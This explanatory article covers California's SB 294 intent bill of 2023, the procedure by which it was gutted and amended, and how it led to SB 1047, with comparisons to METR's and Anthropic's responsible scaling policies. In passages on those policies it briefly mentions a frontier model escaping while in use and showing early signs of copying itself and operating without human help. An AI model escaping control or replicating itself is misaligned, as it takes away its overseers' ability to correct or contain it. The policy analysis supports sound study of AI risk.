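# California's SB 294 of 2023 and the drafting of SB 1047

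## The two bills and how a California bill is made

Senate Bill 294 and Senate Bill 1047 were bills on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session. In September 2023, Wiener used SB 294 to publish a statement of the rules he wanted the Legislature to write for the most capable AI models. The statement was under three pages long, according to TIME, and placed no duty on anyone. On February 7, 2024, he introduced SB 1047, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which contained the definitions, duties and penalties that SB 294 lacked.

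The two bills are procedurally separate. SB 1047 got its own number and started the legislative process from the beginning, while SB 294, whose subject Wiener changed twice, went on to the Assembly as a bill on health insurance. They are connected because Wiener presented SB 294 as a framework that he would fill in over the following months, and SB 1047 is the filled-in version. The dates for SB 294 below come from the California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024), the chamber's official log of each bill's progress.

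| Date | Event | Subject of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2023 | Wiener introduces SB 294 | Housing |
| February 15, 2023 | SB 294 goes to the Senate's Governance and Finance Committee and its Housing Committee | Housing |
| September 13, 2023 | The Senate suspends its rules, and Wiener replaces the text of SB 294 | AI |
| September 14, 2023 | The Senate withdraws SB 294 from Governance and Finance and sends it to the Rules Committee, on its last sitting day of the year | AI |
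| January 3, 2024 | Wiener replaces the text of SB 294 again | Health insurance |
| January 29, 2024 | The Senate passes SB 294 by 31 votes to 7 and sends it to the Assembly | Health insurance |
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | AI |

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version in August, and the Senate accepted the changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

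The printed text of SB 1047 gives its introduction date as February 7. The law firm Akin Gump, in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), instead gives February 8, the day Wiener announced the bill. The Legislature reuses bill numbers, so a search for SB 294 may also turn up an employment law from the 2025–26 session, listed in the bill tracker LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, that is unrelated to Wiener's bill.

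### Frontier models and training computation

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what general-purpose systems can do at the time, so a model that qualified in 2023 may be ordinary three years later. *Senate Bill No. 294* (2023) refers in its findings to "large language models and other foundation models developed at the frontier of the discipline". A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. "Foundation model" is a wider term for any model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

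Capability is hard to write into a statute because there is no agreed scale for it, and developers can learn what a model can do only by testing it once training has begun. The findings in SB 294 state that even leading experts cannot thoroughly predict which abilities later models will show. A rule that applied only after a model had proved dangerous would therefore come late.

So Wiener used a stand-in, the amount of computation that goes into training. A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. These steps are all arithmetic, so one can count the operations. Developers have generally made models more capable by making them bigger and training them on more data, both of which increase the count. They also have to plan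 the count in advance, because they must buy or rent the chips.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of such operations per second, while the bills concern the total. The figure that SB 1047 came to use was 10^26 FLOP, a one with 26 zeros after it. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would need a little under four months. Senator Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of training at this scale above $100 million and described such a model as substantially more powerful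 than any that existed in February 2024.

The case for watching computation in particular rested on how fast it was growing. When Wiener unveiled SB 294, his office's release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, cited "some analyses", without naming them, in which the effective computation behind the largest systems had doubled about every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, a nearly twelvefold rise each year. The release called this seven times faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over a full ten years, that rate would multiply computation tens of billions of times, so the figure probably describes an exceptional period and should not serve as a forecast.

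Computation is also only an input, so two teams can use the same number of FLOP and end up with models of quite different ability if one has better data or methods. A lawmaker who adopts the measure accepts that it will misclassify some models in exchange for a number that a company can calculate before it starts training.

### Wiener and the setting of September 2023

Wiener is a Democrat from San Francisco. In 2018 the Legislature passed his net neutrality law, SB 822, which requires internet providers to treat the traffic on their networks alike. His office calls the law's protections the strongest in the country. He had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee when KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, covered SB 1047 in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*.

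The public argument over AI was less than a year old when Senator Wiener published the text of SB 294 in September 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told United States senators that there needed to be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". Earlier in September, Newsom had signed an executive order telling state agencies to prepare for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. TIME reported that the order called for a "measured approach" that would reduce risks while keeping California the world's leader in AI. Wiener's office said members of Congress were weighing two proposals, but did not name them.

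Wiener told TIME that "in an ideal world" there would be a strong federal scheme, and that California had a history of acting when Washington was slow or did nothing. His office added that the state was home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. With so many companies there, California's rules could matter well outside the state, as Wiener said they would. Newsom's order was in slight tension with both arguments, since a governor who wants to keep an industry has reason to be wary of being the first to regulate it.

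### How a bill moves through the Legislature

The California Legislature consists of a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly and works in two-year sessions, according to *Overview of Legislative Process*, a guide from CALBO, the state's association of building officials. A bill starts when a member of either house decides to carry it, and that member is called its author.

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, while Congress calls that person the sponsor. A California bill's sponsor develops the measure and advocates its passage, and can be a legislator, a private individual or a group, according to the California Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. The sponsor is usually an outside organisation. SB 1047 had three sponsors, all of them advocacy groups. When a legislator pursues his own idea without an outside sponsor, people in the Capitol call the bill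 author-sponsored.

The Legislative Counsel, a lawyer whom the two houses appoint jointly, drafts all bills and amendments with the help of a staff. The Counsel's office also writes the digest, a summary on a bill's first page of how it would change existing law. An author can bring the office anything from a one-line idea to finished text from a sponsor, but the office decides the bill's final legal form.

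SB 4, another Wiener bill from the same session, dealt with housing and followed the usual route. He introduced it on December 5, 2022. A bill gets its number when it is introduced, and introduction counts as the first of the three readings it must have in each house. The Senate Rules Committee, which decides where bills go, referred SB 4 to two policy committees, which judge proposals on their merits: Housing, which approved it 9 to 1, and Governance and Finance, which approved it 5 to 2. Double referral is common when a bill's subject falls under more than one committee.

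SB 4 then went to the Appropriations Committee, which must also pass any bill that spends state money or makes a state agency spend more. The Legislative Counsel notes at the end of a bill's digest whether the bill is fiscal. The committee approved SB 4 by 6 to 1. The bill then had its second reading, when the house takes up any committee amendments, and its third reading, when the full chamber debates and votes. An ordinary bill needs the votes of a majority of all members, present or absent, which is 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. The Senate passed SB 4 by 33 to 2 on May 30, 2023.

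SB 4 began in the Senate, its house of origin. The Assembly then put it through the same steps, with two policy committees, the Assembly's own Appropriations Committee and a floor vote, and passed it 73 to 1 on September 7. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The Senate accepted them on September 11, and Newsom signed the bill on October 11, ten months after its introduction. If he had vetoed it, an override would have required a two-thirds vote in each house.

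A bill that does not finish in the first year of a session can carry over into the second as a two-year bill. According to the news site California Globe, the state constitution requires such a bill to pass its house of origin by January 31 of the second year. The California Senate's log for February 1, 2024 shows the effect of this rule, listing many 2023 bills that went back to the Secretary of the Senate and got no further. One was SB 1, introduced on the opening day of the session. The deadline does not apply to bills introduced in the second year, and senators had already introduced 119 of those by February 1.

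### What an intent bill can and cannot do

In its September 2023 form, SB 294 was an intent bill. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Types of Bills in the California Legislature* (2023), Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who writes guides to the legislative process, defines an intent bill as one that states the Legislature's intent to act on a topic and serves as a placeholder for a later bill. He also describes the spot bill, another placeholder, which makes a trivial change to an existing law. The Rules Committee in each house will not send a spot bill to a policy committee until its author adds substantive content.

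SB 294 is an intent bill, so it has little legal force. Its operative sentence declares only an "intent of the Legislature to enact legislation" on certain subjects, followed by a list of aims. It requires nothing of companies, gives no agency new power, and changes no section of the state's codes. The formal title changed accordingly, from "an act to amend" a named section of the Government Code in the housing version to an act "relating to artificial intelligence" in the AI version. The Legislative Counsel's mark on whether the bill needed a fiscal committee also changed from yes to no, because a declaration costs the state almost nothing. By contrast, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for that bill's April hearing, lists SB 1047 as fiscal. Even if both houses had passed the AI version of SB 294 and Newsom had signed it, it would have been a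 formal statement of purpose that a later Legislature could ignore.

An intent bill gives its author a numbered public text that reporters can cover, companies can object to, and experts can debate the wording of. Senator Wiener's office said lawmakers use the form to gather comment for a time before they amend the bill to add full legal text and send it through the normal process. It cited an Assembly bill for single-payer health care that was following a similar course. TIME reported a schedule in which the full AI text would be ready by January 2024 and the law could take effect at the beginning of 2025 at the earliest.

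An intent bill also lets its author leave details undecided. Wiener had not settled how much computation should bring a model under the rules or which agency should enforce them, and he did not yet have to. But until an author writes down a definition or a duty, critics can judge only whether his aims are sensible, not whether the definition covers the wrong models or the duty is impossible to meet.

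## Choosing the bill and the date

In September 2023 Wiener had the outline of an AI law, but it was too late to introduce it as a new bill that year. The Legislature takes in new bills at the start of each year, and the California Legislature's *2023 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) gave members until January 20 to send their bill requests to the Legislative Counsel. By mid-September the houses were about to go home until January. Wiener could wait and introduce a finished bill in the new year, or publish the outline as a white paper, which would have no standing in the legislative process. He could also replace the text of an existing bill with the outline, making it an intent bill.

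In his office's release, Senator Wiener said the best way to get feedback on an idea was "to put legislative text in print", and that he would collect comments through the fall. Eight months later, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had published the September outline "in order to transparently gather feedback". Both statements come from a legislator promoting his own bill, but they agree, and the plan makes sense on its face.

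If Wiener had waited, he would have lost the autumn and some publicity, because AI policy was in the news that week. The San Francisco Chronicle's report, reprinted in Industry Insider as *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech*, noted that the bill came a week after Newsom's executive order. It also came a day after another group of AI companies had signed a White House pledge on responsible development. A white paper could have drawn on the same publicity, with room for the reasoning that a bill leaves out, but publishing a bill committed him to legislating and told people roughly when he meant to do it.

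The choice also had drawbacks. TIME called the bill "light on details", and reporters lost some precision in turning its broad aims into news. Industry Insider reported in its headline that the bill could create a state agency, but the text left open whether a new or existing agency would do the work.

Publishing a text early also gives opponents more time to organise. Wiener printed SB 294 on September 13 and introduced SB 1047 on February 7, so opponents had 21 weeks before there was a full bill to oppose. It's hard to tell whether anyone used that time. Soon after SB 1047 came out, Wiener told the news site Semafor, in *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, that he had expected people to "start yelling at me, and that has not happened". This is his own account of the first reactions to SB 1047, so it is only weak evidence of how the industry reacted to SB 294.

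He also told Semafor that he had made "quite a few changes" before introduction because of feedback. The intent bill seems to have served its purpose, but he described nearly a year of meetings, which must have begun well before September 2023, so some of those changes might have happened without any printed text.

### The housing bill he emptied

The bill Wiener used had started as a proposal about floor area ratios. Cities limit how much a developer can build by capping this ratio, which is a building's total floor space divided by the area of its lot. A cap of 1.0 on a 5,000-square-foot lot allows 5,000 square feet of floor space. State law already stopped cities from setting the cap below 1.0 for projects of three to seven homes, or below 1.25 for projects of eight to ten.

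SB 294 would have extended that protection to larger buildings. Cities could not have set their limits below 2.5 for projects of 11 to 20 homes, or below 1.25 for every ten homes in larger projects, so the lowest limit for a 40-home building would have been 5.0. After the Senate referred the bill to committee in February 2023, nothing happened to it for seven months. LegiScan's *CA SB294* (2024), a log of the bill's actions and votes, lists no hearing in that time. Because the bill had made so little progress, little would be lost by giving it up.

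People in Sacramento call replacing a bill's whole text in this way "gut and amend." Capitol Weekly's *The Micheli Files* gives the Legislative Counsel's definition, under which amendments remove a bill's contents "in their entirety and replace them with different provisions". The version that the California Legislature printed on September 13 has the new findings on AI first, followed by the cancelled housing sections. Only the bill's number, author and date of introduction survived, and the date proved important.

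On paper, the Senate forbids this. Its Rule 38.5 requires an amendment to be germane, meaning it must relate to the same subject as the original bill, and floor area ratios are hard to connect with large language models. If a senator raises a point of order, the president pro tempore, who leads the Senate, decides whether the objection has merit. If it does, the Rules Committee must rule by the next legislative day. If the committee finds that the amendment isn't germane, the Senate can take no further action on the bill that session unless the author removes the offending parts.

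In practice senators hardly ever object. According to Capitol Weekly, legislators treat gut and amend as part of the process and leave each other's bills alone. LegiScan's log records no challenge to SB 294 in September or in January, when Wiener gutted it again. What the Senate did do both times was send the bill back to the Rules Committee. That fits another Senate rule, under which an amendment that changes a bill's subject creates a new bill. (An editor's note in Industry Insider has SB 294 reaching the Rules Committee "before being withdrawn". The log shows the opposite order: the Senate withdrew it from Governance and Finance and then sent it to Rules.)

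The usual complaint about gut and amend, that it lets an author bring a new proposal to a vote in the last days of a session before anyone has read it, had little bearing on SB 294. Neither house nor any committee ever voted on the AI text, and in January almost four weeks passed between the second replacement of the bill's text and the Senate's vote. For the same reasons, the bill was little affected by Proposition 54, which California voters passed in response to that complaint and which makes each house wait 72 hours before voting on the final version of a bill.

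### Why the AI text needed a new number

Wiener first planned to put the full AI text into SB 294 by January. If he had, the bill would have kept its number and its introduction date, February 2, 2023. That date made SB 294 a two-year bill, subject to January deadlines that did not apply to bills introduced in 2024.

National Law Review's *The Legislature Will Soon Be Back In Town And Facing Imminent Deadlines* (2023) lists the deadlines. Policy committees had until January 12 to hear 2023 bills that cost the state money and send them to the fiscal committees. Committees had until January 19 to report 2023 bills to the floor of their own house, and the house had until the constitutional deadline of January 31 to pass them. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Two-Year Bills*, notes that even bills with an urgency clause have to meet the January 31 deadline. New bills only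 had to be introduced by February 16.

The California Legislature's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) lists January 3 as the day the Legislature returned. A full AI bill moving as SB 294 would have had nine days to get through its policy committees and 28 to get through the Senate. It would have counted as a fiscal bill because it was going to create a state office and a public computing cluster. The table compares the January deadlines with what happened to the health text that Wiener put into SB 294 instead, and with the path of SB 1047.

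| Step in the Senate | Deadline for a 2023 bill | SB 294 with the health text | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in print | No separate date | January 3 | February 7 |
| First policy committee hearing | January 12 | January 10 | April 2 |
| Last committee vote | January 19 | January 18 | By May |
| Passage | January 31 | January 29 | May |

The health text met every deadline, but never by more than two days, even though it had a large head start. Wiener had carried nearly the same proposal the year before as SB 238. LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2023) shows that the Senate passed that bill 32 to 7 in May 2023, so senators had already examined the idea in committee and voted for it. No committee had reviewed the AI proposal, and much of it had not yet been published as statutory language.

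Introducing a new bill caused one delay, because a committee cannot act on a bill until it has been in print for about a month. SB 294 had long since met this requirement. It came back from the printer on February 3, 2023, with a note that the Senate could act on or after March 5. SB 1047 had to wait, but Wiener still gained far more time than he lost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on April 2, 2024, 55 days after its introduction. The committee considered a version dated March 20, so he had been able to revise the text once before any senator voted on it.

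Wiener could have kept an old bill number and avoided the January deadlines by finding a Senate bill waiting in the Assembly and replacing its contents. As Micheli points out, a bill that has already crossed to the other house is exempt from those deadlines. But the Senate's policy committees would then have had no ordinary hearing on the AI proposal, and senators would have voted on it only at the end, on concurrence. For a bill this ambitious, that would have given critics a fair complaint about procedure in addition to any objections to its substance.

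The most likely reason for the new number is that the old one left no time. This is an inference from the calendar, not from any statement by Wiener's office. The full text may not have been ready on January 3, in which case SB 294 couldn't be used for the AI bill and was free for something else. Or Wiener may have had a workable draft and preferred a spring of hearings to a rush in January. He may also have wanted the number for the health proposal, although that wouldn't explain why he waited five weeks to introduce the AI bill.

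In September, Wiener's office had promised "a fully developed policy" moving through the Legislature in January. Wiener introduced one on February 7, nine days before the deadline for new bills. The delay did not change when the law could take effect, because new statutes ordinarily do so on January 1. A bill passed in 2024 would have taken effect at the start of 2025, the earliest date TIME had reported, whether it left the Senate in January or in May. The delay mostly affected people following the proposal by its number, who found on January 3 that SB 294 was now about health insurance.

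### How SB 294 ended

The health version of SB 294 concerned independent medical review, a state process in which outside reviewers decide whether an insurer was right to refuse a treatment. Patients have to request a review, usually after complaining to the insurer. The text that the California Legislature printed on January 3, 2024 would have required insurers to automatically submit many refusals of mental health and addiction treatment for review when the patient was 26 or younger. The Assembly Committee on Health (2024) quoted Wiener's figure that in 2023 reviewers overturned 76 percent of the refusals they reviewed for patients up to age 20.

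Insurers replied that an automatic review of every refusal was excessive, and that submitting clinical notes without a patient's explicit authorisation could break federal privacy law. The Assembly's health committee approved the bill anyway, 12 to 3, on June 4.

Cost was the bigger obstacle. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had stopped SB 238 on September 1, 2023, twelve days before Wiener put the AI text into SB 294, after the bill was estimated to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. *California to again consider proposal to streamline youth mental health care* (He, 2024) reported a new estimate of $1.3 million in the first year, rising to $92.3 million by 2028. Children Now, the advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, disputed the estimate, which came from the state's managed care regulator. The California Department of Finance opposed the bill in its *Department of Finance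 Bill Analysis* (2024).

On July 2 the committee placed SB 294 on its suspense file, where it collects expensive bills to decide on them together. On August 15 it held the bill there, and CalMatters' *SB 294* (2024) lists the final status as failed. SB 294 had contained three different proposals in eighteen months, and none of them became law under that number.

### SB 53, the same device in a better month

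Wiener also began his next attempt at AI legislation with a statement of intent. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which he introduced on January 7, 2025, was a single sentence declaring that the Legislature meant to set safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the findings of a working group that Newsom had set up. SB 294 had contained six findings and a list of five aims. SB 53 could be shorter because SB 1047 had already shown at length what Wiener wanted, and because Newsom had vetoed that bill, which left much of the detail dependent on what the governor's experts would recommend.

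The main improvement was the timing. The California Legislature's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) set a May 23 deadline for fiscal committees to report bills in their own house, 136 days after SB 53's introduction. The AI text in SB 294 had 128 days, from September 13 to the committee deadline of January 19, but the Legislature was away for nearly all of that time, and committees could have worked on the bill for only about the last sixteen days. Unlike SB 294, SB 53 was a first-year bill and could have carried over into 2026 if the drafting had gone slowly.

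Wiener kept the same bill number this time. KQED reported in January 2025 that he planned a more detailed bill in about a month. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described the bill as it stood by July 9, six months after the one-sentence version. It would require developers above a computing threshold to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents.

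## What the SB 294 framework proposed

SB 294 contained no operative rules. Wiener opened its AI text with six findings, which are statements of fact and concern that explain why legislators want a law. He then listed five aims for the law.

### The six findings

In the version of the bill that the California Legislature printed on September 13, Wiener began by saying that AI could already pass the bar exam, imitate the style of particular people, produce realistic images and write working computer code. His next finding described benefits such as wider access to medical care, education, mental health services and translation.

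The third finding concerned people who would use the models to do harm. Wiener named automated cybercrime, the design of biological weapons, and large-scale propaganda and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money, passwords or access. He added that some companies had released language models with early versions of these abilities despite guardrails against them, but he named no company and cited no test. His office's press release was slightly more specific and mentioned a paper, without giving the title, on how a model could run a phishing scam against elected officials by writing messages that seemed to come from constituents.

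Anthropic (2023) came to a similar view six days later. It estimated that its model at the time, Claude 2, sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that people could not easily find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the danger much. That supports the finding's phrase "early versions" but not a stronger claim.

The fourth finding was a single sentence of concern about "dangerous or even catastrophic unintended consequences" from the development or deployment of future frontier models. Including development matters because a law that covered only products on sale would not reach a model that a company had trained and kept to itself. According to Anthropic's document, thieves could steal such a model and use it to make weapons, or the model could escape on its own while staff were using it.

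In the fifth finding, Wiener wrote that AI had a "unique potential for self-reinforcing feedback loops" and that legislators therefore had to act before the harm arrived. He did not explain the phrase, but he probably meant that AI systems could help researchers build better AI systems, which would then help with the next ones. Katja Grace, lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts, made the same point in the release, saying that AI development was "poised to fuel its own acceleration". When TIME quoted the finding, it left out the clause about feedback loops, which was Wiener's reason for acting early.

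Whether the conclusion follows depends on how strong the feedback is. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, legislators can wait to see what goes wrong and then regulate, as they have with most technologies. But if AI speeds it up a lot, a legislature that needs a year to pass a bill will always be late. Wiener gave no evidence that the speedup would be large. The growth in computation that his office cited doesn't show this either, because it came largely from companies buying more hardware.

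The sixth finding was that measures to protect the public should not concentrate power in "a select few corporations", stifle innovation, or make new medical and educational technology harder to afford. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety testing over far more revenue than a small one. Wiener's main answer was to confine the rules to the most advanced models, which would exempt most start-ups. This only partly answers the worry, because a small company trying to catch up with the leaders would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

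### Disclosure above a computing threshold

The first of the five aims took up more space than any other. Wiener wanted standards for the safe development, secure deployment and "responsible scaling" of frontier models in the California market. The means would be a set of disclosure requirements for models that developers trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A developer might have to submit:

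- a concrete plan for responsible scaling, when it meant to use more training computation than the largest models currently available;
- a detailed analysis of the risks its models could pose to public safety, through malicious use or unintended consequences;
- the safeguards it had in place to lower those risks;
- an analysis of whether some levels of AI capability would be too much for those safeguards;
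- details of the tests it ran to get early warning of such capabilities, and how often it ran them;
- a roadmap for how the safeguards would need to improve if the risks grew.

All of this was provisional, because Wiener wrote that the framework "may include, but is not limited to" these items. A statute would also have had to clarify when the scaling plan is due. The framework requires one when a developer goes beyond the largest models "currently available", which could refer to the day the law passed or the day training began. Under the first reading, nearly every large developer would soon owe a plan, while under the second, only a developer about to set a new record would.

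The state could ask for evidence before development of a model began and at checkpoints during very large training runs, when a developer can save a copy of the unfinished model and test it. It could also ask at regular intervals throughout, to account for progress in tooling and fine-tuning. Tooling is the software around a model, such as a program that lets it search the web or run code, and fine-tuning is a short round of further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Both can make a model more capable while adding very little to its FLOP count, so a law based only on the original training run would miss the change.

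A reviewing body could have audited any laboratory whose analysis was unsatisfactory. Wiener did not define a satisfactory analysis or specify what would happen to a laboratory that failed its audit. The text would not have let the reviewing body halt a training run or block a release. The framework was a disclosure scheme, closer to the rules that require listed companies to publish their accounts than to those that require drug companies to get approval before selling a drug.

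### What "responsible scaling" meant

SB 294 does not define responsible scaling. The clearest definition from that month is in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on September 26 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded.

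METR defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections. The policy also specifies when continuing to deploy models, or building more capable ones, would be too dangerous until the protections improve. METR identified five components of a good policy, most of which have a counterpart in Wiener's list.

| Component in METR's definition | What the developer must settle | Closest item in SB 294 |
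|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe | Analysis of capability levels that current safeguards cannot handle |
| Protections | Which present safeguards are necessary to contain the risk | Account of safeguards in place |
| Evaluation | How to catch early warning signs promptly | Details and frequency of tests |
| Response | Whether it will pause if it cannot improve its protections in time | Roadmap for better safeguards, with no mention of a pause |
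| Accountability | How outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments | Submission to a reviewing body, with audits |

The biggest difference is that the SB 294 framework did not require a pause. For METR, the willingness to stop connects the tests to the safeguards. The framework would have required a developer to tell the state what it planned to do about a dangerous capability, but the plan would not have had to include stopping.

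METR argued that such policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when dangerous capabilities appeared and continue when they didn't. But METR conceded that the science of testing for catastrophic risk was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms. A state that required the tests by law would have had the same problem, and would also have had to decide whose test results to believe.

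SB 294 appeared before any major AI company had published a responsible scaling policy. This was unusual, since legislators often write an industry's existing practice into law. The phrase was circulating among a fairly small group, and ARC had advised on the bill. METR's page listed Wiener's press release as one of the places where the idea was discussed.

### Anthropic's policy of September 19

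Anthropic published the first such policy six days after SB 294. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models that posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused. Anthropic had worked out the safeguards for level 3 in some detail and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model.

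The company committed to pausing training, delaying release, or both whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. To detect this, it planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computation a model would have needed without recent improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety margin.

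The sixfold safety margin is wider than the fourfold gap between tests, so a test should catch a model before it becomes dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the alarm should sound for anything above 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at just under 100 units and finds nothing, then tests it again at just under 400, and the alarm sounds while the model is still well short of 600. If the margin were smaller than four, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

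Anthropic also promised to test every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tooling. This is very close to Wiener's third moment for collecting evidence, even in its wording, and the tests during training resemble his checkpoints. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on its policy and ARC had also advised Wiener.

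Anthropic's policy provided for a pause, which SB 294 did not, but it was much weaker on outside control. The company would send its test results to its own board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and would publish them where possible. It could amend the policy with the board's approval, after consulting the trust, and the policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency. No outside body could penalise the company or audit it, whereas SB 294 included an outside auditor.

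METR and Anthropic both said publicly that voluntary policies would not be enough. METR said so in a paragraph it revised in October 2023, after readers worried that it would seem to offer such policies as a good substitute for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to governments in Britain seven weeks after SB 294 came out. He called the policies a prototype for regulation, though he did not want governments to write Anthropic's own version into law (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

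### What became of the voluntary policies

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, counted 11 more companies that had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legislators also drew on these frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

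Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of changes to its policy, and the October 2024 entry lists where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. The failures were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it was also the only judge of how much they mattered.

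A more serious problem appeared as the models improved. In its February 24, 2026 post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial finished.

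The new version dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

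Competition was the main reason. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), citing TIME, reported that Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, saw the change as a sign that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models.

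Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that applied if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three further revisions by July 8.

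This history supports part of the case for SB 294. If a company can't afford a safeguard that its rivals do without, the obvious remedy is a rule that covers all of them. Wiener made a related argument to Semafor in February 2024, when he said that nobody could be completely confident that federal safety standards were binding unless Congress put them into statute. But his 2023 framework would have required companies only to disclose their plans, so a company that spent heavily on safeguards could still have lost ground to one that disclosed a thin plan. The framework's reviewing body would also have had to judge the same ambiguous test results that Anthropic could not resolve with full access to its own models.

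### Information security and liability

Wiener's second aim was a high standard of precaution against harm to society, which he divided into security and liability. On security, he wanted rules to protect frontier models from "advanced persistent threats", including foreign states. Such threats are skilled, well-funded attackers who get into a network and stay there unnoticed, often for months. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can usually remove its safety training at little cost.

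Wiener set a very high standard, perhaps without intending to. Even at level 3, Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed only to make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and expensive for states. In its 2026 post, the company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping a top-priority operation by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. No company could have met SB 294's standard, read literally, in 2023 or early 2026, so a drafter would have had to replace "protected" with something like reasonable protection.

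Wiener wanted to hold liable "those who fail to take appropriate precautions" against malicious uses and unintended consequences that threaten public safety. He left the details to the later legislation or to agency guidance. One possible measure was a duty to retain data, so that investigators could work out what part a model had played in an incident. Another was for malicious users to share liability with anyone who had "foreseeably made powerful AI systems available" to them without appropriate safeguards.

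Sharing liability in this way would give a developer a reason to think about its customers. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would otherwise have a claim mainly against the criminal, who may be abroad or have no money. It is less clear what the developer would have to foresee. Taken literally, the phrase covers a company that could foresee the user getting access to the system, as the developer of a public product almost always could. Wiener more likely meant that the company could foresee the harm. The difference would decide many lawsuits, but SB 294 does not specify which meaning applies.

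### Cloud vendors, economic effects and CalCompute

Wiener also wanted commercial cloud companies to adopt "Know Your Customer" (KYC) practices for any service powerful enough to develop the most advanced models. The term comes from banking, where companies must check who their customers are to catch money laundering. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company instead of buying them might be unknown to the state until it announces a model, but the cloud company would see the order much earlier. Wiener asked only that the practices be "prudent", and did not specify what the company should record or whom it should tell.

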